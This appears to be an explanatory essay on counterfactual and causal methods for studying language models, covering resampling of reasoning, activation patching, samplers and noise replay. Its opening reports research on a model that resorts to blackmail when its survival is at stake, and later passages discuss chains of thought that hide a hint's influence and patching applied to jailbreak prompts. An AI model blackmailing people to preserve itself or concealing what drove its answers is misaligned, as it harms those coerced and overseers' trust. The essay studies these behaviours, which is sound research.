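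Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that the talk of survival is more a rationalisation than a cause. That seems right for the sentences themselves, but self-preservation could still play a part in the blackmail. Every continuation keeps the same prompt, including whatever in the scenario gives the model a reason to protect itself, and this could push the model towards blackmail without acting through any sentence about survival. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

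Macar and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the new sentence, which earlier researchers often wrote by hand. They tried to discourage blackmail with handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, with sentences from other models, and with sentences from the same model in other contexts. All of these had effects close to zero on average. They also had the model itself write many candidate sentences at that point, and picked those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some types of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected, compared with 11.4 per cent of the model's own.

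"Had the model expressed doubt here" is as ambiguous as "had the user been a woman". If the doubt is worded in a way the model would be unlikely to use, the rest of its output tends to continue as if the doubt were absent or to contradict it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference.

### A hint that nobody mentions

Researchers can find out how a hint works by both changing the prompt and resampling the reasoning. The hint may steer the model's written reasoning, or it may affect the final answer directly, because it is still in the context when the model answers. To separate these routes, Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model each exam question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought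 that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the sentences.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was copied, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased a series of small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted runs.

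With 100 runs on each side and rates near 30 per cent, a gap of 10 points is only about one and a half standard errors, so a few of the 40 questions may have been included by chance. The researchers also picked the chains by hand. Even so, the steady rise is hard to explain unless the working carries part of the hint's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reach a similar conclusion through a related analysis and use it to dispute the usual reading of hint studies. They argue that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being a false account of how the model reached its answer. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when given more attempts and more room to write, up to 90 per cent of the time in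 some settings.

### Replacing and removing activations

Researchers can run the same sort of experiment inside the network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as one it refuses, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying), and overwrites the activations at that layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers compute the output from the replaced activations. Ablation overwrites the activations with zeros or an average instead. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the existing activations.

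If h stands for the activations and h' for the new values, such experiments usually estimate

```
average over prompts x of   P(refusal | do(h = h'), x)
   compared with            P(refusal | x)
```

The average covers whichever prompts the researcher collected, and it can hide those on which the edit does nothing or has the opposite effect, as the average effect of "please" did. Researchers also need a baseline for judging the size of the effect, such as the effect of removing random components, which Tiwari and colleagues measured.

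Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example of what each rung lets someone claim. Finding activations that predict refusal is evidence only of an association, as with any other probe result. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, the edit works under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the edit may not work on new jailbreaks. If an edit turns compliance into refusal on one prompt, it would have caused a refusal in that pass through the network, but it may not do so on other prompts.

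They also list common ways in which claims outrun the evidence. Several of these are:

| What people conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| This is *the* circuit (group of components) behind the behaviour | This circuit can produce the behaviour, and others may too |
| The model computes with this concept | A probe can read the concept from the activations |
| The component is necessary for the behaviour | Changing the component is enough to change the behaviour |
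| The concept lies along a single direction | One direction predicts it best in these data |
| The mechanism works beyond the tested prompts | The output is sensitive to it on the tested prompts |

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", but they note that some researchers may use these words out of habit and mean less by them. The figure therefore measures loose wording at least as much as mistaken belief.

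### Whether a vector stands for honesty

A researcher can check what a chosen edit to an open-weight model's activations would have done to the next token's probabilities. Computing those probabilities from a context involves no chance, so the researcher can make the edit, rerun the computation and read off the result. If the probability that the reply opens with a refusal rises from 2 to 90 per cent, then 90 per cent is what the network would have computed from this prompt with those activations. For a whole sampled answer, the researcher would also need the original sampling noise. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too strong for such edits. Their own example counts a successful edit on one prompt as showing what would have happened in that pass.

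The same goes for necessity, which Joshi and colleagues also place on the third rung. To find out whether a component was necessary for a particular refusal, a researcher can remove it and rerun the prompt. The researcher has to define "remove", because setting the component to zero, to its average value or to its value on another prompt can give different results. Joshi and colleagues are right that the researcher also has to specify what stays fixed, but once the question is fully stated, a rerun answers it.

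Their doubts are much stronger when a claim says what the activations represent. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model admit ignorance on 40 per cent of hard questions instead of 10. Rerunning any one question shows exactly how the vector changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the vector represents honesty. A vector that made the model hesitant about everything would have the same effect on hard questions. If the model also starts to deny knowing things it does know, "honesty" is the wrong name. Even if the vector passes that test, it may change several things at once, or work through a shortcut that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on new kinds of prompt, leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged and combines predictably with other edits.

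Controlled supervision here means examples in which the concept of interest changes separately from others. If every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about illness, no analysis of the activations can separate mood from topic, however much computing it uses. Separating them requires other examples, such as a cheerful text about illness.

### Activations that no text would produce

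The problem of the handwritten sentence is also more severe for edited activations. In normal use, the context determines every activation, so only certain combinations occur. Adding an arbitrary vector to a layer almost always produces a combination that no text produces. Patching in values from another prompt is less severe because the network computed each value, but the patch still combines them with activations from the original prompt.

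A toy network shows how badly this can mislead. Two activations, a and b, are both 1 when a request is risky and both 0 when it is safe. A later layer computes a refusal score:

```
score = 2a + 10 × |a − b|
```

Here |a − b| is the size of the difference between a and b. On any real prompt they are equal, so the score is 2 for a risky request and 0 for a safe one. If a researcher patches a from 1 to 0 on a risky request and leaves b alone, the score rises to 10. The researcher might conclude that a prevents refusals, although in every ordinary run a higher value of a goes with a higher score and contributes to it. The patched result is true of the network, but it describes a state that the network never enters without patching.

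Joshi and colleagues point out that patching and steering can also change how the rest of the network processes the edited variable. The effect may then depend on where the new values came from or how strongly the researcher applied them. Researchers can check an edit against a method that keeps activations close to those the network normally produces.

Bogdan and colleagues ran such a check by comparing two methods. In one, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, from later text to one chosen sentence, and measured how much the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. They acknowledge that this assumes the block doesn't push the model into abnormal behaviour. The other method, resampling, doesn't need that assumption. The results agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 chains of thought, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising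 to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention targets the direct link between two sentences, while resampling also captures indirect links. But the correlation is low enough that effects of the block itself could also account for much of the disagreement.

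## Whether a sampled output has a definite counterfactual

A chatbot refuses a certain request half the time, and it still refuses half the time when the user rewords the request, so the average effect of the rewording is zero. These rates are consistent with two possibilities. The rewording could leave the outcome of every run unchanged, or it could change every outcome, turning each refusal into an answer and each answer into a refusal.

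A toy model can show either pattern. Suppose an output is a refusal if its first token is "Sorry" or "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), and an answer if its first token is "Sure".

| | Sorry | Sure | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| original wording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| new wording | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that the sampler lays the probabilities end to end in the order of the table and picks the token on which a single random number, U, falls. Under the original wording, values of U below 0.5 give "Sorry" and the rest give "Sure". Under the new wording, values below 0.5 give "Sure" and the rest give "I", so every run switches between refusing and complying. If the sampler instead uses the order "Sorry", "I", "Sure", no run switches, because values below 0.5 give a refusal under both wordings and the rest give "Sure" under both. The token probabilities are the same with either order, so no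 number of fresh runs could distinguish the two samplers.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. One patient took the drug and died. If the drug does nothing, this patient would have died anyway. But a hidden trait could divide patients into two equal groups, one that recovers only with the drug and one that recovers only without it. In that case, this patient would certainly have survived without the drug. Both accounts predict the same result for every trial.

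Counterfactuals are slightly more constrained for a sampler than in nature. If two prompts gave exactly the same probability to every token, a sampler that uses only the probabilities would pick the same token from the same noise. The toy chatbot can switch between refusing and complying with the same noise because the two prompt wordings lead to different refusal tokens.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

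Bareinboim and colleagues say that a rung of the ladder *collapses* to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher. If the third rung collapsed to the second, experimental data would be enough to answer every counterfactual question about the model. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the rungs almost never collapse.

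"Almost never" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from all those with the same finite set of explained variables, the chance that any rung collapses in it is zero, as long as the probabilities are spread smoothly over the models. For the upper two rungs, the proof takes two values of the noise that lead to different outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability. The swap leaves every experimental result unchanged but changes some counterfactual probability.

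An outcome with probability zero is still possible, and engineers don't draw their programs at random. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X. Anyone who learns from experiments that Y always equals X can answer every counterfactual question about the pair. A language model at temperature zero is a similar exception, because its answer is a fixed function of the context. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds that the third rung collapses to the second in some models, but the second never collapses to the first without added assumptions.

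Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference, and that much of the work in their field is about which assumptions make it possible. If the noise is independent of the prompt, for example, observing a full context and setting it give the same distribution of answers.

Chen and Du study classes of models whose assumptions identify counterfactuals completely, meaning that all models that meet the assumptions agree on every counterfactual. In one class, the noise and the outcome match one to one once the causes are fixed, so the noise can be inferred from the outcome. Token sampling doesn't fit this class because a range of random numbers leads to the same token. At a positive temperature, a model's token probabilities therefore aren't enough to determine its counterfactuals, and we also need to know how the sampler uses its noise.

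### Two samplers and three tokens

The sampler in the refusal example, which uses a single random number and a fixed order of tokens, is called an inverse-transform sampler. A Gumbel-max sampler draws a separate random number for every token from a Gumbel distribution, by computing −log(−log u) with a new u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Both samplers pick each token with exactly the probability the network assigns it.

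Suppose a model samples from tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and produces B. A different prompt would have changed the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Which token would the model have produced in that run under the different prompt?

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse transform, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 10/13 | 3/13 |
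| Fresh noise | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With inverse transform sampling in the order A, B, C, token B originally covers the numbers from 0.5 to 0.8. The run produced B, so its random number was in that range. Under the new prompt, A covers 0 to 0.2, B covers 0.2 to 0.5 and C covers 0.5 to 1. C now covers all of B's old range, so the run would certainly have produced C.

In the order B, A, C, token B covers 0 to 0.3 under both prompts, so the run would certainly have produced B again. Of the six possible orders, the four with B first or last give B, and the two with B in the middle give C.

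The Gumbel-max result takes more work. It helps to rewrite the sampler as a race. If E is a random waiting time that exceeds any value s with probability e^(−s), then −log E has a Gumbel distribution. Picking the largest log p − log E is the same as picking the smallest E/p. Each token therefore "arrives" at time E/p, and the earliest one wins. For B to win the race under both prompts, it has to beat A and C each time:

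```
original prompt:   E_A > (5/3) E_B   and   E_C > (2/3) E_B
new prompt:        E_A > (2/3) E_B   and   E_C > (5/3) E_B
both prompts:      E_A > (5/3) E_B   and   E_C > (5/3) E_B
```

If E_B equals t, the last line holds with probability e^(−10t/3). Averaging over t gives

```
P(B under both prompts)  =  integral of e^(−t) × e^(−10t/3) dt
                         =  1 / (1 + 10/3)  =  3/13

P(B under new prompt | B under original)  =  (3/13) / 0.3  =  10/13
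```

Token A cannot win under the new prompt. It would need E_A to be less than two thirds of E_B, but we know from the original run that E_A is more than five thirds of E_B. C therefore wins with the remaining probability of 3/13.

With fresh noise, the fact that the run produced B plays no part, and the new prompt's ordinary probabilities apply.

The inverse-transform and Gumbel-max samplers can give different counterfactual probabilities only when there are three or more tokens to choose from. With two tokens, the one whose probability rises is still sampled in every run where it was sampled before. This is true of both samplers, and reversing the order of the inverse-transform sampler's two segments doesn't change it.

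### Counterfactual stability

The Gumbel-max sampler is older than its use for counterfactuals, which comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) wanted to check treatment policies learned from patient records. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About a tenth of these patients died under the doctors' policy but, according to their model, would most likely have lived under the learned one. A doctor could then read those patients' records and judge whether the claim was plausible. In the worked example it was implausible, because the model did not include the patient's glucose level and the learned policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

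To get such verdicts, they needed some rule for how chance would have fallen under the other policy. They found that inverse transform could give strange results. In their example, four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 occurred, so with the outcomes in numerical order, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, a number in that range produces outcome 3. The other action would therefore have changed the outcome from 2 to 3, even though it leaves outcome 2 as likely as before and makes outcome 3 less likely. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places in the order, the other action would have changed the outcome to 4 instead.

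Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that excludes the odd result, which they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred with probability p_i and would have had probability p'_i under the change. Then the counterfactual outcome cannot be some other j if

```
p'_i / p_i   ≥   p'_j / p_j
```

In words, another outcome can replace the one that occurred only if its probability rose by a larger factor, or fell by a smaller one, than the original outcome's. They proved that the Gumbel-max sampler always satisfies this condition. Its noise stays fixed, so a losing outcome can overtake the winner only if its log-probability rises relative to the winner's. Stability tends to keep a language model's counterfactual text similar to the original, which is why Chatzi and colleagues find it attractive.

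In the example with tokens A, B and C, the factors are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. Stability therefore rules out A when the run produced B, but it allows either B or C. For these two prompts, a sampler could satisfy stability while changing any share of B runs to C, from none to all. Both inverse-transform answers in the table satisfy it here, as does Gumbel-max. Oberst and Sontag knew of no general sampler besides Gumbel-max that satisfied their condition, and they left open whether one existed. Beckers reports that Haugh and Singal showed in 2023 that many models satisfy it for any given set of probabilities, and that these models' counterfactuals can differ widely. Accepting stability is therefore not yet a reason to accept 10/13.

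There is also no general reason to accept stability. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test it, because a sampler that violates it produces the same outcomes with the same frequencies. They present it as a way to make assumptions match our causal intuitions. Intuition may be the best guide available for a hospital patient, but a chatbot's sampler is code that may well be unintuitive.

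Chatzi and colleagues note that their sampler may also violate the condition when combined with top-k or top-p sampling, both ordinary settings. Suppose A, B and C start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a new prompt makes them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the software keeps only the top two tokens each time. The original run produced B. B's probability has doubled, the largest proportional increase of the three, so stability requires the counterfactual output to be B. But the software discarded C in the original run, so the result gives no information about C's noise. Under the new prompt C is in the top two, and its noise may be large enough for it to win. The race calculation gives C a probability of 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

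### Why two research groups specify the sampler

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both start from the gap that the hierarchy theorem describes and conclude that answering counterfactual questions requires an exact sampling mechanism. Both then choose the Gumbel-max sampler, for somewhat different reasons.

Chatzi and colleagues want counterfactual text that stays close to the original, and a method that takes almost no computation to run. Ravfogel and colleagues appeal to the precedent of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people choose between options by adding random noise to the value of each and picking the highest total. They show that if a sampler works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for every token, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution to reproduce softmax probabilities. (Thurstone himself used normally distributed noise.)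 Assuming that the sampler works this way then identifies the counterfactuals.

Thurstone's model has long been useful for studying human preferences, but that isn't evidence about how a given server picks tokens, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim it is. They call their choice a simple first step and say that other natural choices exist. Their argument shows that only Gumbel noise works within one family of samplers, which doesn't include inverse-transform samplers.

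### Beckers's case for fresh noise

Beckers argues that for most purposes there is no need to specify a sampler. He distinguishes two ways to understand a sampled output. On the literal reading, a computer is deterministic and gets its "random" numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes them from a starting value, or seed. A causal model of the run must then include the generator, the seed and the sampler. On the idealised reading, the context fixes the probability of each token, but which token comes up is truly random, and no hidden noise variable explains it.

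Beckers represents the idealised reading with a *nondeterministic* causal model, which gives each variable a probability distribution for every setting of its causes. Pearl's three steps don't apply, because there is no noise to infer. Beckers instead uses the rule that the observed run shows only how each variable turned out given the causes it actually had, not how it would have turned out given other causes. So a variable keeps its value if its causes stay the same, and otherwise gets its ordinary probabilities under the new causes.

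His theorem applies this rule to a changed prompt:

1. The network reads the whole context before each token, so the prompt is among the causes of every token.
2. If the prompt changes, every token in the answer therefore has at least one changed cause.
3. No token keeps its value on the strength of the original run, and each gets its ordinary probability given the new context.
4. The product of these probabilities is the ordinary probability of the new answer under the new prompt.

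In symbols, for any x* that differs from x,

```
P(y* under x* | x, y)  =  P(y* | do(x*))
```

In what Beckers calls the simple semantics, we find out what a model might have written under another prompt by running it on that prompt. This works with any commercial chatbot and requires no access to its sampler. The three rungs of the ladder then give the same numbers. He stresses that they still mean different things, since one statement is about what happened and another is about what might have happened.

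The theorem depends on a language model generating each token from all the text before it. In a system where each state depends only on the previous one, a changed run may later reach the state the original run had at the same step. The variables after that step would then have the same causes as in the original run, so by his rule they would keep their values.

On the idealised reading, each refusal by the chatbot that refuses half the time had an even chance of being a refusal under the other wording, so its responses are neither all fixed regardless of wording nor all reversed by it. The reading also replaces some ranges with single values. In the earlier example, a model answered B in 50 of 100 runs with a hint and 20 of 100 without, so the hint could have caused 30 to 50 of the B answers. On the idealised reading, each of those 50 answers had a 0.8 chance of being something else without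 the hint, so the expected number is 40.

The same reasoning seems to extend to a change in the middle of an answer, because all the later tokens depend on it. Researchers could then answer a counterfactual question about a run by replacing one sentence in its chain of thought and resampling what follows, without recovering the original noise. Much of the evidence they loosely call counterfactual would then be counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

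### Where the simple semantics runs into trouble

Beckers gives an example that can be used against his own view. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities and produces 1, and another prompt would leave those probabilities unchanged. Under the simple semantics, the chance that the model would have produced 1 with the other prompt is one in a thousand, whereas counterfactual stability makes it certain. Beckers uses the case to show how strongly stability favours the original output.

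But that result doesn't require stability. Any sampler that reads only the probabilities would return 1 again from the same noise, because its input would be the same. The simple semantics also produces a sudden jump. If the prompt had been the same, the run would certainly have produced 1, but if the prompt had contained an extra blank space that the network ignores, it would have produced 1 with probability 0.001.

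This matters for counterfactual explanation, one of the uses Beckers has in mind, which looks for a small change to the input that would have produced a very different output, to show what mattered. He objects that stability makes such changes unnecessarily hard to find, but fresh noise can make them too easy to find. The blank space would change the number with probability 0.999, so it would look like an excellent explanation of why the model picked 1. A user who compared the two prompts' probabilities would see that the space explains nothing, but that comparison is between interventions and doesn't require any statement about the original run.

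Beckers also argues that the Gumbel-max sampler adds a bias beyond stability. In an example he takes from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and a change makes them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Outcome 1 occurred under the original probabilities. The simple semantics gives outcomes 0 and 2 counterfactual probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while Gumbel-max gives them about 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers says that nothing in the observation supports the shift towards outcome 2.

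If a Gumbel-max sampler produced the outcome, however, the observation does support the shift. Outcome 1 was selected, so neither rival had a very large noise value, and both had the same upper limit on their totals. Without large values, the noise is less likely to outweigh the bigger boost that the change gives to outcome 2. If a different sampler produced the outcome, Beckers is right that the shift has no basis.

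He offers a way to build in stability without any sampler, by striking out the outcomes that stability forbids and rescaling the new probabilities of the rest. For the run that produced B in the three-token example, this removes A and gives B a probability of 0.3/0.8, or 3/8, and C 5/8. The method has a cost that shows up in the averages. Oberst and Sontag prove that in a structural causal model, the counterfactual results of all runs must average out to the ordinary results under the change. With the rescaling method, runs that produced A may become anything, runs that produced B become B or C, and runs that produced C stay as they are:

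```
share of A under the new prompt  =  0.5 × 0.2                      =  0.10
share of B                       =  0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/8          ≈  0.26
share of C                       =  0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5/8 + 0.2    ≈  0.64
```

The model would really produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Beckers presents such rules as deliberate biases for particular tasks, so he may accept the discrepancy. But they don't work for dividing an average effect among individual runs. The simple semantics itself passes this test.

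### Whether a new sampler makes a new model

Beckers's main objection to the two research groups is that their method fits neither reading. On the literal reading, the sampler is part of what produces the text, so a program with a different sampler is a different model. On the idealised reading, the model contains no sampler, so it has no place for Gumbel noise. Yet both groups include the sampling process in their causal model and then replace it with one they chose, as if the model stayed the same.

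Assuming Gumbel noise doesn't change the model for association and intervention questions, since all token probabilities stay the same. But it can change the answers to counterfactual questions. An inverse-transform sampler with the order A, B, C would have turned the B run into C, and no analysis that assumes Gumbel noise will reveal this.

How much this matters depends on how the original text was generated. Chatzi and colleagues generate theirs with a Gumbel-max sampler, so their counterfactuals describe the program that actually ran. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from a finished text. If a different sampler produced that text, their result describes how another program with the same probabilities could have behaved.

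Programs with different code can still be the same sampler in this sense. A program that divides each token's probability by an independent exponential waiting time and picks the largest result runs the race described above, so it gives the same counterfactuals as Gumbel-max. Chen and Du show that models can agree on every counterfactual without having identical noise variables. The noise only has to link the outcomes under different conditions in the same way.

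Beckers also argues against taking the actual sampler so seriously. Suppose the software uses the time of execution as its seed, and someone ran a prompt on Tuesday. Read literally, "What would the output have been under the other prompt?" and "What would it have been under the other prompt on Wednesday?" can have entirely different answers. The day of the week has nothing to do with the request, so he concludes that literal counterfactuals are of little use beyond one exact implementation. He compares this with probabilistic programs, which include random choices and whose meaning computer scientists usually define through probabilities rather than the details of the random number generator.

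Sensitivity to the seed is a good reason not to describe a *model's* behaviour with counterfactuals about single runs. A safety report, for example, shouldn't explain a chatbot's dangerous advice by the seed used that day. But asking what a particular run would have produced with a different prompt and the same seed is different from asking what it would have produced if both had changed. A roulette ball might have landed elsewhere if the croupier had released it a day later, but we can still ask whether a different bet would have won on the spin that took place. The question about the particular run likewise has an answer, although sensitivity to the seed makes it hard to obtain without good records.

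### If the deployed sampler is known

If an operator's code shows that the service uses inverse-transform sampling with the tokens ordered A, B, C, then the run that produced B would have produced C under the new prompt, even though no one recorded the random number. In most cases, as with Gumbel-max here, knowing the sampler but not the noise gives only a probability for each counterfactual output.

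This answer may still be disappointing, because a counterfactual that changes with the numbering of tokens can be true of the run but reveals very little about what the network learned. Developers number the tokens in a vocabulary for their own convenience. If they had put B before A, the same run would have produced B under both prompts, and no user could have noticed any difference in the service. Other details of the code can matter too. A program that sorts tokens from most to least probable before it draws, which is a convenient way to apply top-p, would also give B, because B comes second under both prompts and covers 0.5 to 0.8 each time.

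Beckers agrees that if the noise is known from such implementation details, the counterfactual probability of any output is 0 or 1. He thinks using these details is impossible in practice because a language model is stateless, meaning it keeps no internal record of its computation. But the software around the model can keep a record, as it does in the method of Chatzi and colleagues.

Most users of commercial chatbots know neither the sampler nor the noise. Even if they knew the token probabilities in the three-token example, the chance that the B run would have produced B again under the new prompt could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the chance that it would have produced C. The chance of A could be anything from 0 to 2/3, because A's total probability under the new prompt is 0.2 and the B runs make up 0.3 of all runs. The simple semantics doesn't narrow these ranges if the question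 is what the actual software would have done, but it does give the distribution of answers to the new prompt, which is often what the user wanted to know.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe together

The statistician Philip Dawid raised a more general objection to counterfactuals in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). Nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without a drug, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can therefore learn how often each outcome occurs with the drug and without it, but never how the two outcomes are paired within a patient. Dawid argued that they shouldn't draw conclusions that depend on this pairing. He also objected to the assumption, which he called fatalism, that each patient's response to every treatment is fixed in advance.

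Many practical decisions can ignore the pairing between a run's output and what that same run would have produced under a different prompt. An operator choosing between two wordings of a chatbot's instructions needs to know how often each leads to a refusal, and those totals are the same whichever individual runs would have switched. The pairing matters when someone asks about responsibility for a particular output, much as a court in a malpractice case asks whether the patient would have been harmed without the doctor's mistake.

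Dawid's premise can fail for software. If the sampler is known and its random numbers were recorded, someone can run the program under both prompts with those same numbers and see both outputs. The assumption of fixed responses then accurately describes a deterministic program. His objection still applies in full when the only evidence is a finished text and a table of token probabilities. In that case 10/13 follows from the choice of sampler, and further sampling from the model could not confirm it or count against it.

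Philosophers have argued about a related problem, the use of "would" when chance is involved. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis held that "if the prompt had been different, the model would have written C" is true only if the model writes C in all the possible situations closest to the actual one. If it writes C in some of them and B in others, then it *might* have written C, but it is false that it would have. Robert Stalnaker held that such a "would" statement can be neither true nor false. On either view, if an idealised language model gives both tokens a chance, we can say only that it might have written C, and Beckers accordingly asks what the output might have been.

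But true chance does not always rule out a claim about what would have happened. In an example usually credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Many people accept that the person would have won by betting, even if the toss was pure chance, because the bet had no influence on the coin. Similar reasoning seems to apply to a sampler that gets its random numbers from a physical device instead of a pseudo-random generator. The prompt has no influence on the number, so it seems reasonable to hold the number fixed and ask which token the sampler would have picked given a different prompt. This is clearest when the device produced the number before the prompt arrived. If a physical process instead chose the token directly, with odds set by the context and no separate random number, there would be nothing to hold fixed, and we could only list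 the tokens it might have produced, with their probabilities.

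## Replays that reuse the original random numbers

Anyone who runs a language model can hold its random numbers fixed, as long as they arrange it before the model writes the answer. Chatzi and colleagues do it like this:

1. While the model writes the original answer, save the state of the random number generator before each token.
2. Pick one token of the answer and choose a replacement for it.
3. Keep everything before that token and put the replacement in its place.
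4. For the next position, restore the generator to the state saved for that position. It then produces the same Gumbel noise as in the original run, one number for every token in the vocabulary.
5. Run the network on the new text so far, add the old noise to the logarithms of the new probabilities, and pick the token with the largest sum.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the sampler picks the end marker.

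Saving the generator's state instead of the noise keeps the record small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the noise for a 500-token answer would be 50 million numbers. In the PyTorch software library, the state takes 16 integers per token, or 8,000 for the whole answer.

### Why the original seed is not enough

Saving only the seed and running the model again from it works if the answer starts again from its first token. The software draws no random numbers for the prompt, so the first token of the answer gets the first batch of noise however long the prompt is.

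Restarting the generator from the original seed fails if the change comes in the middle of an answer. Say the original answer begins "My favorite color is blue. It is", with each word and full stop counting as one token. A user changes "blue" to "purple", feeds "My favorite color is purple" back to the model and restarts the generator. The next token is the sixth in the answer, but it gets the noise originally used for the first token, "My". Every later token also gets noise from five positions too early. Restoring the saved states avoids this.

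The replacement may also be longer or shorter than what it replaces. The equations Chatzi and colleagues use allow any text at step i, and the token after it still gets the noise of step i + 1. But nothing corrects for length differences that arise later, as the model generates text.

Suppose the original run wrote "she sailed north at dawn", and the replay begins "she then". The natural next word is "sailed", but it would now be the third word instead of the second. The random number for "sailed" at the third position is unrelated to the one that helped select it at the second. From here on, reusing the original random numbers does little to bring back the original words, even where they would fit well.

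de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, describe a way around this, which they developed to make a model answer similar questions in similar ways. They attach the noise to tokens instead of positions. The sampler starts with one noise value for each token in the vocabulary. When a token wins, it gets a new value, and the other tokens keep theirs after a correction. The correction is necessary because a token that has just lost can't have had a very high value, and reusing its value unchanged would distort the next draw. If a losing token's noise was at the 30th percentile, and anything above the 60th would have made it win, the correction moves it to the 50th (0.3 / 0.6). They prove that every text still has exactly the probability that the model gives it.

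They tested this on 300 questions, each paired with a paraphrase. Another model scored the similarity between the two answers out of 100. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the average score was 71.2 with independent noise, 76.7 with noise shared by position and 80.1 with recycled noise. For the version trained to follow instructions, the averages were 85.6, 86.8 and 87.4.

Even with Gumbel noise, the answer to "What would this run have written?" can depend on how the noise is aligned with the text. For a program that draws its random numbers in order, one batch per token, aligning by position gives the right answer, because the fortieth token would have received the fortieth batch whatever came before it. Recycled noise gives the right answer only if the program also recycled its noise in the original run, though it may still be closer to what people mean when they ask for the same story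 with one thing changed.

### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story about a captain, with a happy or sad ending. In the model's story, Captain Lyra searches for years for the Golden Isle, which grants a wish to whoever finds it. When she reaches for its treasure, the island fades away, and she realises she has lost her crew and family for nothing. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and let the model write the rest again.

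With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after three words of the second sentence and went on to include a goddess and a carved box. When the original noise was reused, the second sentence was identical, and the first difference came in the third, where "Lyra finally spotted" became "she finally spotted". The plot then changed too, with Maeve wishing for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, and the story ending with a kiss at sunset.

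They tried three other edits to the first sentence, again with the original noise. When they renamed the ship, a rival captain defeated Lyra on the beach. When they changed "sea" to "blue", she was reunited with a lover who had drowned. When they deleted the word "trusty", the story stayed the same until its last few words, which left the captain lost at sea instead of haunted by what might have been. The deletion shortened the opening, but each later token probably kept its original noise, because such a long match would be very unlikely if every later token had received its neighbour's noise.

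The noise was the same in both versions, so the change of name turned Lyra's sad ending into Maeve's happy one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model associates the name Maeve with romance. A new name shifts the token probabilities slightly, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the story then depends on that choice. Changing "sea" to "blue" also led to a reunion, though that change has no obvious connection to love.

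### Two thousand edited answers

Chatzi and colleagues tested whether replays generally stay close to the original. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, another small open-weight model, answer the same 2,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then made two edited versions of each answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half. Each replacement was another token to which the model assigned a high probability at that point. For each version, the model generated the text after the edit twice, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise.

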